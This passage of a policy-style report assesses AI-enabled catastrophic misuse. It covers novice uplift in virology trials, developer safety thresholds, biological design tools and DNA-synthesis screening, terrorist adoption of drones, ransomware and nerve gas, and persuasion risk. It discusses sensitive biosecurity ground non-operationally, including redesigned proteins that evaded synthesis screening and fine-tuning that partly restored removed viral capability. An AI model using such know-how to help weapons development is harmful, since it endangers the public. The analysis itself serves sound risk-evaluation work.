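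With AI, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high. The study's headline claim that they were 4.16 times as accurate is based on an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of right to wrong answers in each group. On a test of virology troubleshooting, the novices' average score rose from 5% to 28%, above the 22% that experts scored without AI. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time.

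AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, where people scored 58% without it and 53% with it. Everyone had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this made the task a test of reading rather than of searching for information. The result is less reliable because part of the instructions was missing and the models refused some requests. Still, it fits the idea that much of AI's help is in finding the right source.

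### How both results can hold

Chance in a small sample can't easily explain the gap between the two studies. A 3.5-fold effect lies outside the 95% ranges that Hong and colleagues calculated for a typical laboratory task and for their main measure, so the studies must have measured different things.

Repeated attempts are one likely reason. Suppose a novice has a 5% chance of getting a step right without AI and a 17% chance with it. On the first try, AI multiplies the success rate by 3.4. If novices can tell when they have failed and make 20 independent tries, the chances of success rise to 64% without AI and 98% with it, so AI multiplies the success rate by only 1.5. Laboratory participants had eight weeks and unlimited attempts, so those without AI had time to catch up on anything they could learn by searching.

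Performance can also improve by a large ratio and still be poor. Even with AI, novices in the computer study got more than 80% of their answers wrong. In a laboratory, one early mistake can ruin weeks of work.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis of the trial by RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio, attributes many of the laboratory failures to bad advice. One task began with a choice of materials that participants could work out entirely at a computer. Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but only 12 finished the task. According to the notebooks, many had requested right and wrong materials together and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made their last attempt with a combination and method that could have worked. The success rate at the bench was therefore perhaps as high as 12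 in 29 (41%) instead of 12 in 56 (21%), which suggests that poor hands-on skill stopped fewer people than it had seemed to.

The 29 may also have been the most capable participants, in which case 41% is too optimistic for the rest. But the finding weakens the simplest explanation of the two studies, that AI helps with thinking and not with physical work, because in mid-2025 AI often failed at the thinking too. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so a repeat of the trial might well show a larger effect.

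### Is tacit knowledge much of a barrier?

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments put too much weight on tacit knowledge, since a model can teach the important steps if people can put them into words. They cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. They also held long conversations with three AI models from 2024 and judged that the models gave accurate guidance for recreating live poliovirus.

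This is weaker evidence than a trial. Making explosives is chemistry, and living material can fail in ways that chemicals don't. Nobody followed the models' instructions in a laboratory either, so Brent and McKelvey could show that they were accurate but not that a novice would succeed with them.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) make a more careful case in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* by dividing the barrier into three kinds of skill. Muscle memory, such as that needed to handle small volumes of liquid, takes days to learn with a teacher and weeks without one. Learning to follow a long procedure in the right order takes weeks or months. Learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years. They argue that people lump these skills together, so the difficulty of the last makes the whole barrier look higher than it is. American universities awarded about 131,500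 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and high-school students learn basic laboratory techniques every year.

The reply is that an attacker must succeed at every step. Expertise and physical execution still limit lone actors, as Chan and colleagues point out, while organised groups can pool skills and equipment. Even that may not be enough. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists but failed to make an effective biological weapon. Students also learn with teachers, working equipment and tested procedures, all of which would-be terrorists may lack.

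The laboratory trial partly supports each side. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, although Hong and colleagues had expected tacit knowledge to make this task difficult. This result supports Jia and colleagues on basic skills. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the three central tasks, even with everything they needed in the room.

The argument that the barrier is low also weakens the case for blaming AI. If basic skills were always easy to acquire and the instructions were already online, novices could have made these weapons before chatbots existed. The total risk would then be higher than people thought, but AI's share of it would be smaller. Anyone who claims that AI greatly increases the risk has to say which obstacle it removes. Troubleshooting is the best candidate, because it is slow to learn, hard to look up and something recent models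 do well. It is also where a novice most needs to tell good advice from bad.

### From a trial to a judgment about biology

No trial can measure the risk of a biological attack directly, because researchers can't ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen. Instead, they use proxy tasks, which are safer but need similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues propose first checking whether performance on a proxy predicts performance on similar tasks. This would help, but nobody can check whether performance on a safe task predicts performance on a dangerous one.

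Hong and colleagues' trial may exaggerate the danger because participants didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory, avoid the police or release anything. It may understate the danger because each person had at most 156 hours, whereas in its 2025 threshold Anthropic imagined an attacker with funding and up to a year. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

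A small trial can also miss a large effect if success is rare. Suppose AI raised a novice's chance of completing a difficult project from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. This tenfold increase could matter a great deal if thousands of people tried, but a trial with 77 AI users would have a 46% chance of producing no successes. Researchers would need about 300 AI users for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

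For this reason, Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to stop reporting "no significant difference" as if it meant safety. They want each trial to state the smallest effect worth worrying about, such as a fivefold increase, and test whether the true effect is smaller. Hong and colleagues' range for a typical task ends at 2.62, so their result is somewhat reassuring by that standard about the models they tested. It is less reassuring by Anthropic's standard, because the company considers even a modest increase in this risk a high priority.

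Trials also don't show who would try to make a biological weapon. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases of worrying biological research that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which the users were scientists. Five cases can't establish who the typical attacker would be, and a company may more easily spot a scientist's detailed questions than a beginner's vague ones. But if most dangerous users already have training, tests on complete novices study the wrong people. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university biology may gain more than beginners, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. They want developers to report uplift separately for each level of expertise.

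### What developers decided

Developers have had to choose safeguards while these disputes continue. For Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic ran a trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet averaged 25% of the available marks, and people with Opus 4 averaged 63%, or 2.53 times as much. People using a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 42%.

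Anthropic had set 2.8 times as the level that would indicate a need for its stricter safeguards, which include real-time conversation filters and stronger protection against theft of the model. Opus 4 fell short of that level, but Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway because it could no longer rule out the need for them. Deloitte's specialists had also questioned the model for three days and noted substantially increased risk in some parts of the process.

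The 2.53 figure is a ratio of marks and is a poor measure of success. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, so the AI group would have scored zero on a count of workable plans. The marks do show that AI improved the plans, which is useful to know if the next model might fix the remaining errors.

In a 2026 trial with a harder task and more skilled people, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons, to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 possible errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people using Claude Mythos Preview made 4.3 errors on average, and the 10 using the older Claude Opus 4.6 made 6.6. Nobody wrote a procedure that would have worked, and the Mythos group's average was well above the 1.8 errors that Anthropic had set as a sign of notable capability. If trained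 biologists couldn't get a working procedure from the model, a novice presumably couldn't either. Anthropic still found it hard to be confident which side of the novice threshold the model was on, and released it only with strong filters.

Anthropic calls this threshold CB-1. A model reaches it by significantly helping people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. A separate threshold, CB-2, covers novel weapons. During 2026 the company became less hesitant about CB-1:

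- In June, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities.
- In July, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 the same way.
- In September, Anthropic went further and judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 does have them, though it held this judgment "with some uncertainty".

Anthropic concluded that none of the three had reached CB-2. A company can decide to apply safeguards as if a model had crossed a threshold without any evidence that a novice has succeeded. The September judgment, however, is a claim about what the model can do, and no published laboratory trial has yet tested a model of that generation with novices.

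## Biological design tools in the hands of experts

The standard example of raising the ceiling on harm is a trained biologist who uses biological design tools to create a pathogen worse than any in nature. In 2023 Sandbrink contrasted this with the wider access that language models give novices, and acknowledged that much of the danger was still speculative. Researchers have since used design tools to create working viruses, though only ones that infect bacteria.

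### What the tools do

Biological design tools learn from data such as the DNA sequences of genes or the amino acid sequences of proteins. Some predict the shape a protein will fold into. With others, a researcher specifies a shape or function and the tool proposes sequences that might have it. The most ambitious tools generate whole genome sequences. These designs are strings of letters, and someone still has to make the molecule and test whether it works.

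These tools can produce designs that evolution has not. Chan and colleagues describe an AI-designed fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with its closest known relative. People build these tools mainly for medicine, where they can propose proteins that bind to a disease target or break down a harmful molecule.

Making a dangerous organism takes much more than designing a working protein. Chan and colleagues treat designing a protein, writing a genome, producing a living organism and giving that organism hazardous properties as separate achievements. A pathogen capable of causing a catastrophe would probably need several hard-to-achieve properties at once, including the ability to spread between people, and an entirely new sequence can have none of them.

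### New viruses, harmless to people

The most advanced public result comes from King, Driscoll and colleagues, in *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, which *Science* published in August 2026. They tested whether AI could write a complete, working genome, using as a template a small, well-known bacteriophage, a virus that infects only bacteria. According to CAS, a scientific information service, the team synthesised nearly 300 of the designed genomes and recovered 16 working viruses. A mixture of the new viruses overcame bacteria that had evolved resistance to the template, while a comparable mixture of natural bacteriophages could not.

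About one design in twenty worked. That is impressive for whole genomes written by a machine, but it also means the team needed a laboratory and many attempts. Pappas reports in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* that the new viruses were also more than 90% similar to existing ones.

As of September 2026, Chan and colleagues knew of no published study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen from start to finish and a laboratory had confirmed that it worked. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because responsible scientists would not attempt the experiment. King and colleagues used a model whose developers had excluded human-infecting viruses from its training data. This precaution was largely voluntary, and Chan and colleagues cite a later study in which further training partly undid it, though the recovered ability was modest.

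### Can DNA suppliers recognise a redesigned protein?

Many laboratories buy their DNA from commercial suppliers, which gives those suppliers a chance to stop a dangerous design before it is made. Many suppliers voluntarily compare each order with known dangerous sequences. Design tools threaten this check because they can rewrite a protein so that it keeps roughly the same shape but has an unfamiliar sequence.

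In *The Paraphrase Project*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) worked with four DNA-synthesis companies to test screening tools against redesigned proteins of concern. They made the redesigns entirely on computers, using openly available software, and found that existing tools could not reliably detect them. The team then helped develop and deploy patches. An earlier account of the project, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, reports that the patched tools detected, on average, 97% of the redesigned proteins that seemed most likely to work.

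A computer had predicted which designs were "most likely to work". In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested redesigned proteins in the laboratory, using harmless proteins in place of dangerous ones. They found that a redesigned protein could have the right predicted shape and still not do the original's job. They concluded that the design tools of the time could not reliably produce proteins that both worked and escaped detection. Even checking the designs took a lot of time, skill and resources.

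In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (July 2026), Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues gave the patched software a harder test by running it on only pieces of each sequence. They used 5,505 proteins of concern, most of them redesigned, and 1,036 harmless ones to check for false alarms. Two of the four screening tools did well without further changes and exceeded the standard in a US government framework. Updated versions of the other two performed better than the originals.

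The sample favored the screening software because it included only redesigned proteins that at least three of the four screening tools had already caught when shown the whole sequence. The designs also came from the original project, so the study provides little evidence of how well screening would work against newer design tools.

All of this screening depends on a threat resembling something already known. Wittmann and colleagues expect it to fail if design tools become able to make working proteins that barely resemble natural ones, which current tools seem largely unable to do. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes software that would predict what a protein does, starting with toxins because they are the easiest case. No such system was ready for use by July 2026.

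A redesigned toxin doesn't fit neatly under either the floor or the ceiling, because designing it takes some expertise and it need not be any more poisonous than the original. The redesign stops a defence from working, which makes an old kind of attack more likely to succeed. As with other changes in the chance of success, an evaluator could call this net new only by including the defence in the description of the outcome.

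### Should the ceiling come first?

The case for giving priority to the ceiling of harm is that there may be no defence against a new pathogen and no precedent for the damage it could do. Vaccines, diagnostic tests and DNA screening all start from known threats, so a new pathogen might get past several of them at once. The damage could also exceed that of any past outbreak. Some biologists think that evolution forces natural pathogens to trade off how easily they spread against how badly they harm their hosts. Sandbrink worries that design tools could one day produce pathogens that escape this trade-off, and doesn't rule out one that threatens humanity's existence.

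States might also become more interested in biological weapons. The United States never included the ones it developed in the 1960s in its war plans, because they had a short shelf life and could harm friendly troops. Iraq never used its own, probably because it doubted that they would work and feared retaliation. More predictable weapons could change such decisions by giving states a reason to want them. The novice case has no close parallel, because there a chatbot gives ability to someone who already wants to do harm.

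The main objection is that very few people could use these tools to cause more harm than was possible before. They would need expertise in design, a laboratory, time and a reason to cause mass death. For these reasons, Sandbrink considers bioterrorism with a designed pathogen unlikely. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) adds that designers still have only limited control over what the tools produce and need laboratory tests to establish whether a design works. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* goes further, arguing that design software poses no risk by itself because the risk begins when someone makes the protein. That is true of the software in isolation, but it would be equally true of a chatbot's instructions, which developers have not ignored.

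Known pathogens are also already dangerous, and a group skilled enough to build a new one could probably copy an old one with less work and more confidence in the result. The marginal risk from a design tool is therefore the extra harm the new weapon would cause compared with the one the group would otherwise have used, multiplied by the small chance that such a group exists.

This reply is convincing about terrorists in the near term, but less so about states, which have the laboratories and the staff. Chan and colleagues expect states to gain relatively less from AI because they start from a high level, though they note that even a modest improvement could matter more in a state's hands. The reply also depends on design remaining a job for specialists.

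### General models that operate the tools

Sandbrink foresaw three ways language models could make advanced biological design available to more people. The models could let users operate design tools in ordinary language, help them turn designs into physical material, or surpass the specialised tools at design.

There are now early examples of at least the first two. Chan and colleagues describe CRISPR-GPT, a system that uses a language model to plan gene-editing experiments. Junior researchers successfully edited genes with it. On ABC-Bench, every AI agent tested beat the median human expert at several tasks that connect digital design to laboratory work. In three follow-up experiments, a laboratory robot correctly assembled DNA by following instructions written by an OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude has also designed new proteins autonomously, and laboratory tests confirmed that they bind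 to their targets.

All of these uses were legitimate, but they undermine the division between a chatbot for novices and a design tool for experts. A junior researcher who edits a gene with an AI agent's help has gained an ability that experts already had. If the same agent can run a new design tool, the researcher may also gain abilities that experts acquired only last year.

The two effects multiply. In an example with invented numbers, language models raise the yearly chance of a successful attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and design tools raise the deaths per attack from 10,000 to a million.

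| Expected deaths a year | Without language models | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Without design tools | 10 | 100 |
| With design tools | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Language models alone add 90 expected deaths a year, and design tools alone add 990. Together they add 9,990, more than nine times the sum of their separate effects. An evaluator who tested each kind of tool separately and added up the results would miss most of the danger. The table assumes that everyone who can carry out an attack can also use the design tools, which is far from true today. How close it comes to being true will depend on how well general models learn to run those tools.

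Meta's 2026 framework lists the ability to design and carry out work with biological design tools among the capabilities that could help skilled groups make more dangerous weapons. A general model can therefore count as raising the ceiling on harm even if someone else's software produces the design. Chan and colleagues likewise want evaluators to test an agent together with its tools, since the combination can do things that the model alone cannot.

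### Novelty and the evaluator's job

A strict novelty criterion favours risks that raise the ceiling of harm, because a pathogen that nobody could make before is new under any description. OpenAI and Meta also count a novice's copy of an old weapon as new, but only because they consider who the attacker is.

Meta's and OpenAI's other criteria favor testing risks from known pathogens. Meta wants a causal path that it can simulate, and OpenAI wants a risk that it can measure. Both criteria are much easier to meet for a known pathogen, because the steps involved are known. For an unprecedented one, evaluators don't know which steps would be necessary or what success would look like on a computer.

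Meta's description of the ceiling is less strict than its net-new criterion suggests. In its scenario for novel biological weapons, a group with extensive resources can "meaningfully accelerate" the weapons' development. Such a group might have succeeded without AI, only later. The outcome would then count as net new only if its description includes the time taken, which Meta's "e.g." permits.

The two cases also need different experiments. Novice trials can test for a raised floor, but testing for a raised ceiling requires experts. The usual comparison with expert performance is limited evidence of a raised ceiling. Meta suggests judging some results against the performance of domain experts, and ABC-Bench uses the median expert. A model that beats the median expert could still raise only the floor, by bringing weaker specialists up to the level of stronger ones without letting the best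 do anything new.

A suitable trial would give strong specialists a difficult but harmless design problem. One group would have existing design software, and the other would have the same software plus the new model. If the first group had no software, the model's measured benefit would include help that the older tools already provide. Such trials would be small, because few people are qualified to take part, and expensive, because someone has to make and test the designs.

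Companies' tests of their own general models would also miss many of the design tools. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Of the tools that the survey team examined closely and classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source. Specialised tools are also harder to safeguard than chatbots, because they work with sequences and shapes and cannot detect a user's purpose and refuse a request. *Risky Business*, from the non-profit security organisation NTI, describes a method for screening user inputs to protein design tools, but concedes that protections have developed more slowly than the technology.

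Evaluators will need to repeat whatever tests they choose. Allison Berke of the research institute RAND told Pappas that nobody has a good sense of whether AI would go from early signs of being able to design viruses to the full ability within a year or within six months. Ikonomova and colleagues offer their harmless proteins as a benchmark for new design tools, which would at least let evaluators see when AI starts to produce redesigned proteins that work and escape detection.

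## How terrorists and criminals took up earlier technologies

A capability test shows what people could do with an AI model, but not what attackers would choose to do with it. The best evidence on their choices is how they responded to earlier technologies. Most used new tools to do more of what already worked. The main exception is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which shows how badly an ambitious weapons programme can go and how long its leaders may keep trying.

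### Aum Shinrikyo's germs and nerve gas

Aum began as a Tokyo yoga studio in the 1980s and became a cult that expected the end of the world. In 1990 its leader, Shoko Asahara, and 24 followers ran for parliament. The campaign cost about $7 million, and Asahara won 1,783 votes. He concluded that people outside the cult were not worth saving and ordered his lieutenants to obtain the bacterium that produces botulinum toxin, one of the most lethal poisons known. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs what happened next, using interviews with and letters from members, some of them on death row.

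The cult brewed an estimated 450 tonnes of liquid and sprayed it from trucks at targets that included two American naval bases, Narita airport and the parliament building. The spraying harmed nobody, and the authorities did not notice it. One member slipped into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of illness. In 1992 the cult switched to anthrax, and the following year it sprayed the bacteria from the roof of its Tokyo building, which led neighbours to complain about the smell. Takahashi, Keim and colleagues later tested a sample and found a strain that Japanese vets used to vaccinate animals (*Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993*, 2004).

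Neither the cult nor Danzig and colleagues could establish which step had failed. The researchers trace much of the trouble to secrecy. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, had trained on viruses and had little practical experience with bacteria, but the leaders trusted him and could not advertise for someone better. The cult avoided suppliers who might keep records and built its own equipment, which leaked and broke. When an attack failed, Endo blamed the sprayers and others blamed the bacteria, and they had no outside expert to settle the argument.

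Bleek, a researcher who worked on the early stages of the study, writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the failure had more than enough causes. Even if the cult had obtained a dangerous strain, it would probably have struggled to grow it and then to spread it. Rosenau (2001) had already concluded, in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, that mass-casualty bioterrorism was harder than people often claimed. Asahara came to believe that American officials talked up biological weapons to lure terrorists into wasting their time.

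The cult's chemical programme did better. Masami Tsuchiya, who had a master's degree in chemistry, worked largely from published literature and made a small amount of the nerve agent sarin within about a month. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig as saying that a properly trained chemist can "follow the recipe", whereas growing bacteria takes practice. Chemical results are also easier to check, so the cult knew roughly what it had.

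Even so, the cult never came close to making sarin on the scale its leaders wanted. They planned to produce 70 tonnes in a factory that the United Nations later valued at $30 million. But they did not know how to turn a laboratory process into an industrial one, and the factory never produced any. In June 1994 the cult released laboratory-made sarin in the city of Matsumoto. The attack killed eight people, but the judges it was meant to kill survived.

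Police pressure then damaged the programme more than any technical problem did. In January 1995 newspapers reported traces of sarin near the cult's compound, and the leaders ordered their stock destroyed. In March they learned that police would raid them within days, so they hurriedly made a new batch and attacked the Tokyo subway on 20 March. The new sarin was 35% pure, about half the purity of the batch used in Matsumoto. Five men carried eleven bags of it onto trains and punctured eight.

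Aum's subway attack killed thirteen people. The official count of injured people passed 6,000, but Danzig and colleagues think that only a few hundred suffered serious physical harm. According to *Toxic Terror* (Tucker, 2016), Aum probably killed fewer people on the subway than a conventional bomb would have, despite its money and scientists.

Several prominent Americans nevertheless predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) revisited those forecasts long after their deadlines had passed. The forecasts show the danger of estimating risk from a dramatic first case. But Aum's record isn't wholly reassuring, because the cult returned to its weapons programmes after every setback and its designs improved. Tomomasa Nakagawa, the doctor who worked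 on the sarin, believed that Aum would have achieved mass production within a few more years if the police hadn't stopped it.

### Drones bought off the shelf

The Islamic State, the armed group that held large parts of Iraq and Syria in the mid-2010s, bought small commercial drones and modified them.

The Islamic State's first known kill with a drone came in October 2016, when Kurdish soldiers brought one down and took it back to their base, where a bomb hidden inside it killed two of them. Rassler, al-`Ubaydi and Mironova (2017) point out in *The Islamic State's Drone Documents* that nobody had carried out such an attack before, so the soldiers had little reason to suspect the device. Booby traps are ancient, but this one worked because hiding a bomb in a drone was new. That advantage shrinks once other soldiers hear about the attack.

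Within three months the Islamic State was dropping munitions from drones, a method that didn't depend on surprise. In January 2017 it released a video showing nearly a dozen of these drops, which the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy judged fairly accurate. An American general quoted in VICE's *How the Islamic State Gets Its Drones* described a day in early 2017 when 70 drones flew and the Iraqi offensive "nearly came to a screeching halt". At one point twelve were overhead, and the troops below could respond only with small arms.

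The Islamic State used consumer drones, so much of its achievement was organisational. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) examines how the group obtained and scaled up its fleet. Two brothers from Bangladesh appear to have shaped the programme, using companies in Britain, Spain and Bangladesh to buy supplies. Internal papers recovered in Mosul show managers trying to run the drones as a regular programme, with its own purchasing and workshops.

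Under the companies' definitions, this case could count as net new or not. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, already flew military drones supplied with Iran's help, and armies have dropped explosives on infantry for more than a century. But a group without a state sponsor's aircraft could now do it cheaply, dozens of times a day. An evaluator in 2015 could have called the outcome net new because of who could do it or how little it cost, or dismissed it as a small bomb delivered in a different way.

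There was less reason to copy the method in the West, where attackers already had simpler and deadlier options. RANE's *Beyond the Buzz* (2017), an assessment by a risk-intelligence company, expected a home-made drone attack there to kill far fewer people than a shooting or a vehicle attack. This may be changing, because the war in Ukraine has produced drones that fly further, faster and in greater numbers. The Combating Terrorism Center's *On the Horizon* argues that these developments are steadily lowering the barriers for violent extremists.

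### Ransomware for rent

Ransomware took much longer to spread. The first known example was mailed to victims on floppy disks in 1989. It locked their computers and displayed a demand for $189, to be sent to a post office box in Panama. Mail was a poor way to collect ransoms, and ransomware became a large business only after criminals could take payment in cryptocurrency, as those behind CryptoLocker did in 2013.

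A second change opened the ransomware business to people who couldn't write the software. Developers began to rent it to affiliates, who break into a victim's network, install it and share the ransom with the developer. Other criminals specialise in selling stolen passwords. Nobody needs every skill, and the developer can profit from far more attacks than one team could carry out. Suppose a developer working alone can extort five victims a month. If 100 affiliates each extort one victim that month and hand over 20% of the ransom, the developer earns the equivalent of 20 ransoms instead of five, assuming all the ransoms are the same size.

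The May 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, shows how the arrangement works. Someone used a single stolen password to enter the company's network through a remote-access account. The company shut down a pipeline that carried much of the East Coast's fuel and paid a ransom of 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million. Elliptic, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, found that 15% went to DarkSide, the group that developed the ransomware, and 85% to the affiliate.

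Successful methods also spread by imitation. In late 2019 a ransomware gang called Maze began publishing the files of victims who refused to pay, which put pressure even on companies that could restore their data from backups. Within a year many rival gangs had copied the tactic.

The growth of ransomware is a reason not to treat amplification as the lesser danger. The attacks were of known kinds, and most of the growth came from recruiting more people to carry them out, yet by 2021 ransomware threatened national fuel supplies.

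### Why familiar attacks usually come first

Research on terrorism fits much of this record. Adam Dolnik's 2007 book *Understanding Terrorist Innovation*, which includes Aum among its cases, describes most terrorist groups as conservative. They stay with guns and bombs and improve them gradually, because they can lose members and their reputation if an operation fails. Audrey Kurth Cronin's 2020 book *Power to the People* compares the spread of dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle. Cronin argues that violent groups adopt technologies that are cheap, easy to get, simple to use and already proven, so they rarely choose the most advanced.

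Commercial drones met those conditions, unlike biological weapons. The theory also explains why adoption can look negligible for years and then rise quickly. Early users have to solve problems of supply, training and payment, after which others can copy or buy their solutions. The delay may depend little on the central invention. Ransomware criminals lacked a practical way to collect payment for 24 years, while the Islamic State needed only a few years to exploit cheap camera drones.

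An evaluator therefore can't learn much from the absence of sophisticated AI attacks soon after a model is released. A more useful warning sign would be someone turning an expert's method into a product that other attackers can use without understanding it.

Aum doesn't fit the theory so well. Danzig and colleagues found little strategy behind its choice of weapons. Its leaders were devoted readers of science fiction who discussed plasma guns and giant mirrors in space, and germs and nerve gas appealed to them for similar reasons. A general preference for reliable methods is a poor guide to groups like Aum, and these groups matter most to an evaluator worried about mass death.

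### AI in two bombings

The first well-documented uses of chatbots in American bomb attacks look like cautious adoption. On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army special forces soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before it exploded. According to Fortune (2025), police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain rounds of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. According to an earlier report in Fortune (2025), the explosion caused seven minor injuries and almost no damage to the hotel, partly because the steel-sided truck absorbed much of the blast.

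The local sheriff, Kevin McMahill, called the use of AI a "game-changer". According to MPR News (2025), he said this was the first case he knew of in the United States of someone using ChatGPT to help build a particular device. According to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*, OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given Livelsberger publicly available information and warned him against illegal activity. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that account, but the questions the police described support it, since a search engine could have answered most of them. AI may have saved Livelsberger time, but nothing the police released shows that it enabled him to do anything he couldn't have done without it.

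The bombing in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025 was much more powerful. Guy Bartkus blew up a car outside a fertility clinic, killing himself and injuring four others. Federal prosecutors said that records from an AI chat application showed him researching how to make powerful explosions. They also charged Daniel Park with sending him large quantities of a chemical used in explosives, and said that the two had experimented together in Bartkus's garage. They did not say whether the bomb would have failed without the chatbot.

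Neither man invented a new kind of attack. Vehicle bombs go back at least to 1920, when someone blew up a horse-drawn wagon on Wall Street. The cases show that attackers now consult chatbots, as they consulted search engines and printed manuals before, but they don't establish uplift. Likewise, the FBI's count of AI-linked fraud doesn't show how much of that fraud AI caused. To estimate uplift, investigators would have to find out what the attacker had already tried, which problems the chatbot solved and how long the alternatives would have taken. They rarely publish that much detail, and when the attacker is dead they may never find out these things.

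Two cases are also a poor sample. Police learned about the chats because they could examine the attackers' devices and accounts. Someone who used AI more skilfully might hide it better, and a plot that police stopped early might never become public. Criminal groups have adopted AI more widely for fraud and hacking, where it fits into a business they already run.

### Which limits would AI remove?

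Past attackers may have stuck to familiar methods only because they lacked the skills for anything else. If so, their record is a poor guide to what they will do with an AI system that supplies those skills. Drones and ransomware support this objection. In both cases, a product made a difficult task much easier, and people who could not have built the product soon began using it.

Aum is a harder test because its failures had several causes, and AI would not have affected them all equally. A capable model might have made up for some of Endo's missing training. It might also have helped the cult's biologists understand why they were failing, which Danzig and colleagues show they could not work out themselves. Secrecy kept them from getting an outside opinion, but they could have discussed their failures with a chatbot without bringing another person into the conspiracy.

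But Aum's leaders also ignored good advice from their own people, and better information does not help much in an organisation that punishes people for acting on it. When Hideo Murai, who ran the cult's science, designed a truck to disperse sarin, the engineer who had to build it warned that it would catch fire. Murai told him to build it anyway. The truck caught fire during the attack, and one of the attackers was badly poisoned. Later Tsuchiya objected to an inferior way of making sarin and got a severe scolding. Asahara demanded results at impossible speed, and his followers treated his orders as divine.

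The remaining limits are motive, money, materials and secrecy. AI affects them to different degrees:

- **Motive.** Few people want to kill thousands of strangers, and a chatbot that explains how to do it does not by itself make them want to. Persuasion by AI could in principle change this, but that is a separate risk.
- **Money.** Aum had plenty, and it still failed. For poorer attackers AI can replace some paid expertise, though it can't pay for a laboratory.
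- **Materials.** Information doesn't produce a dangerous strain or a tonne of chemicals. Suppliers' checks and police attention therefore still matter even if everyone has expert advice.
- **Secrecy.** This is the limit that AI could weaken most, because it could let a small group do work that once required recruits, and do it faster.

The longer a weapon takes to make, the more chances the police have to discover the project. Danzig and colleagues offer the rule of thumb that a bomb-maker needs days to make a weapon, a chemist weeks, a biologist months and a nuclear terrorist years. If the police had a 5% chance of discovering a project in any month (an invented figure), a two-year project would have a 29% chance of staying secret to the end. If AI cut the work to one year, the chance would rise to 54%. The need for secrecy will still hold attackers back, but it will limit them less as the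 work gets quicker.

Chatbots can also make secrecy harder. A company that runs a model can see requests that a library would never record, and it may block the user or alert the police. In Las Vegas and Palm Springs, the chat records were discovered only after the bombs had gone off. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private hardware avoids this monitoring.

The histories therefore suggest that most attackers who take up AI will probably use it first for attacks they already understand, and that the volume of attacks could rise sharply once someone packages the difficult parts for others. They don't show which attackers will do the most harm. The exceptions are likely to be groups like Aum, with unusual motives and some scientific talent. Novices need not be the main concern in such groups. The worrying biological research that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 came from scientists,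 and most novices in the 2025 laboratory trial failed with or without AI. For a determined group that already has a scientist like Tsuchiya, a model may be most useful for working out why the last attempt failed.

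## Persuasion: dropped by OpenAI, kept by others

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a possible source of catastrophe, alongside weapons and hacking, until it dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Five months later, Google added a closely related risk to its own safety framework. The disagreement is a useful test of the net-new rule because propaganda is an old harm, but nobody could previously hold a private conversation with each of several million voters.

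### The original scale

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, model autonomy, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It rated a model's persuasive ability mostly by which kinds of human persuasion the model could match. Strong persuasion usually takes a lot of work, such as holding a long conversation or producing a polished podcast, but a model could produce persuasive content up to its own level at almost no cost.

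| Level | How persuasive the model is | What OpenAI expected |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Negligible impact |
| Medium | Like a typical newspaper opinion piece, or a talk with a randomly chosen person | Significant help for biased journalism, political campaigns and typical scams |
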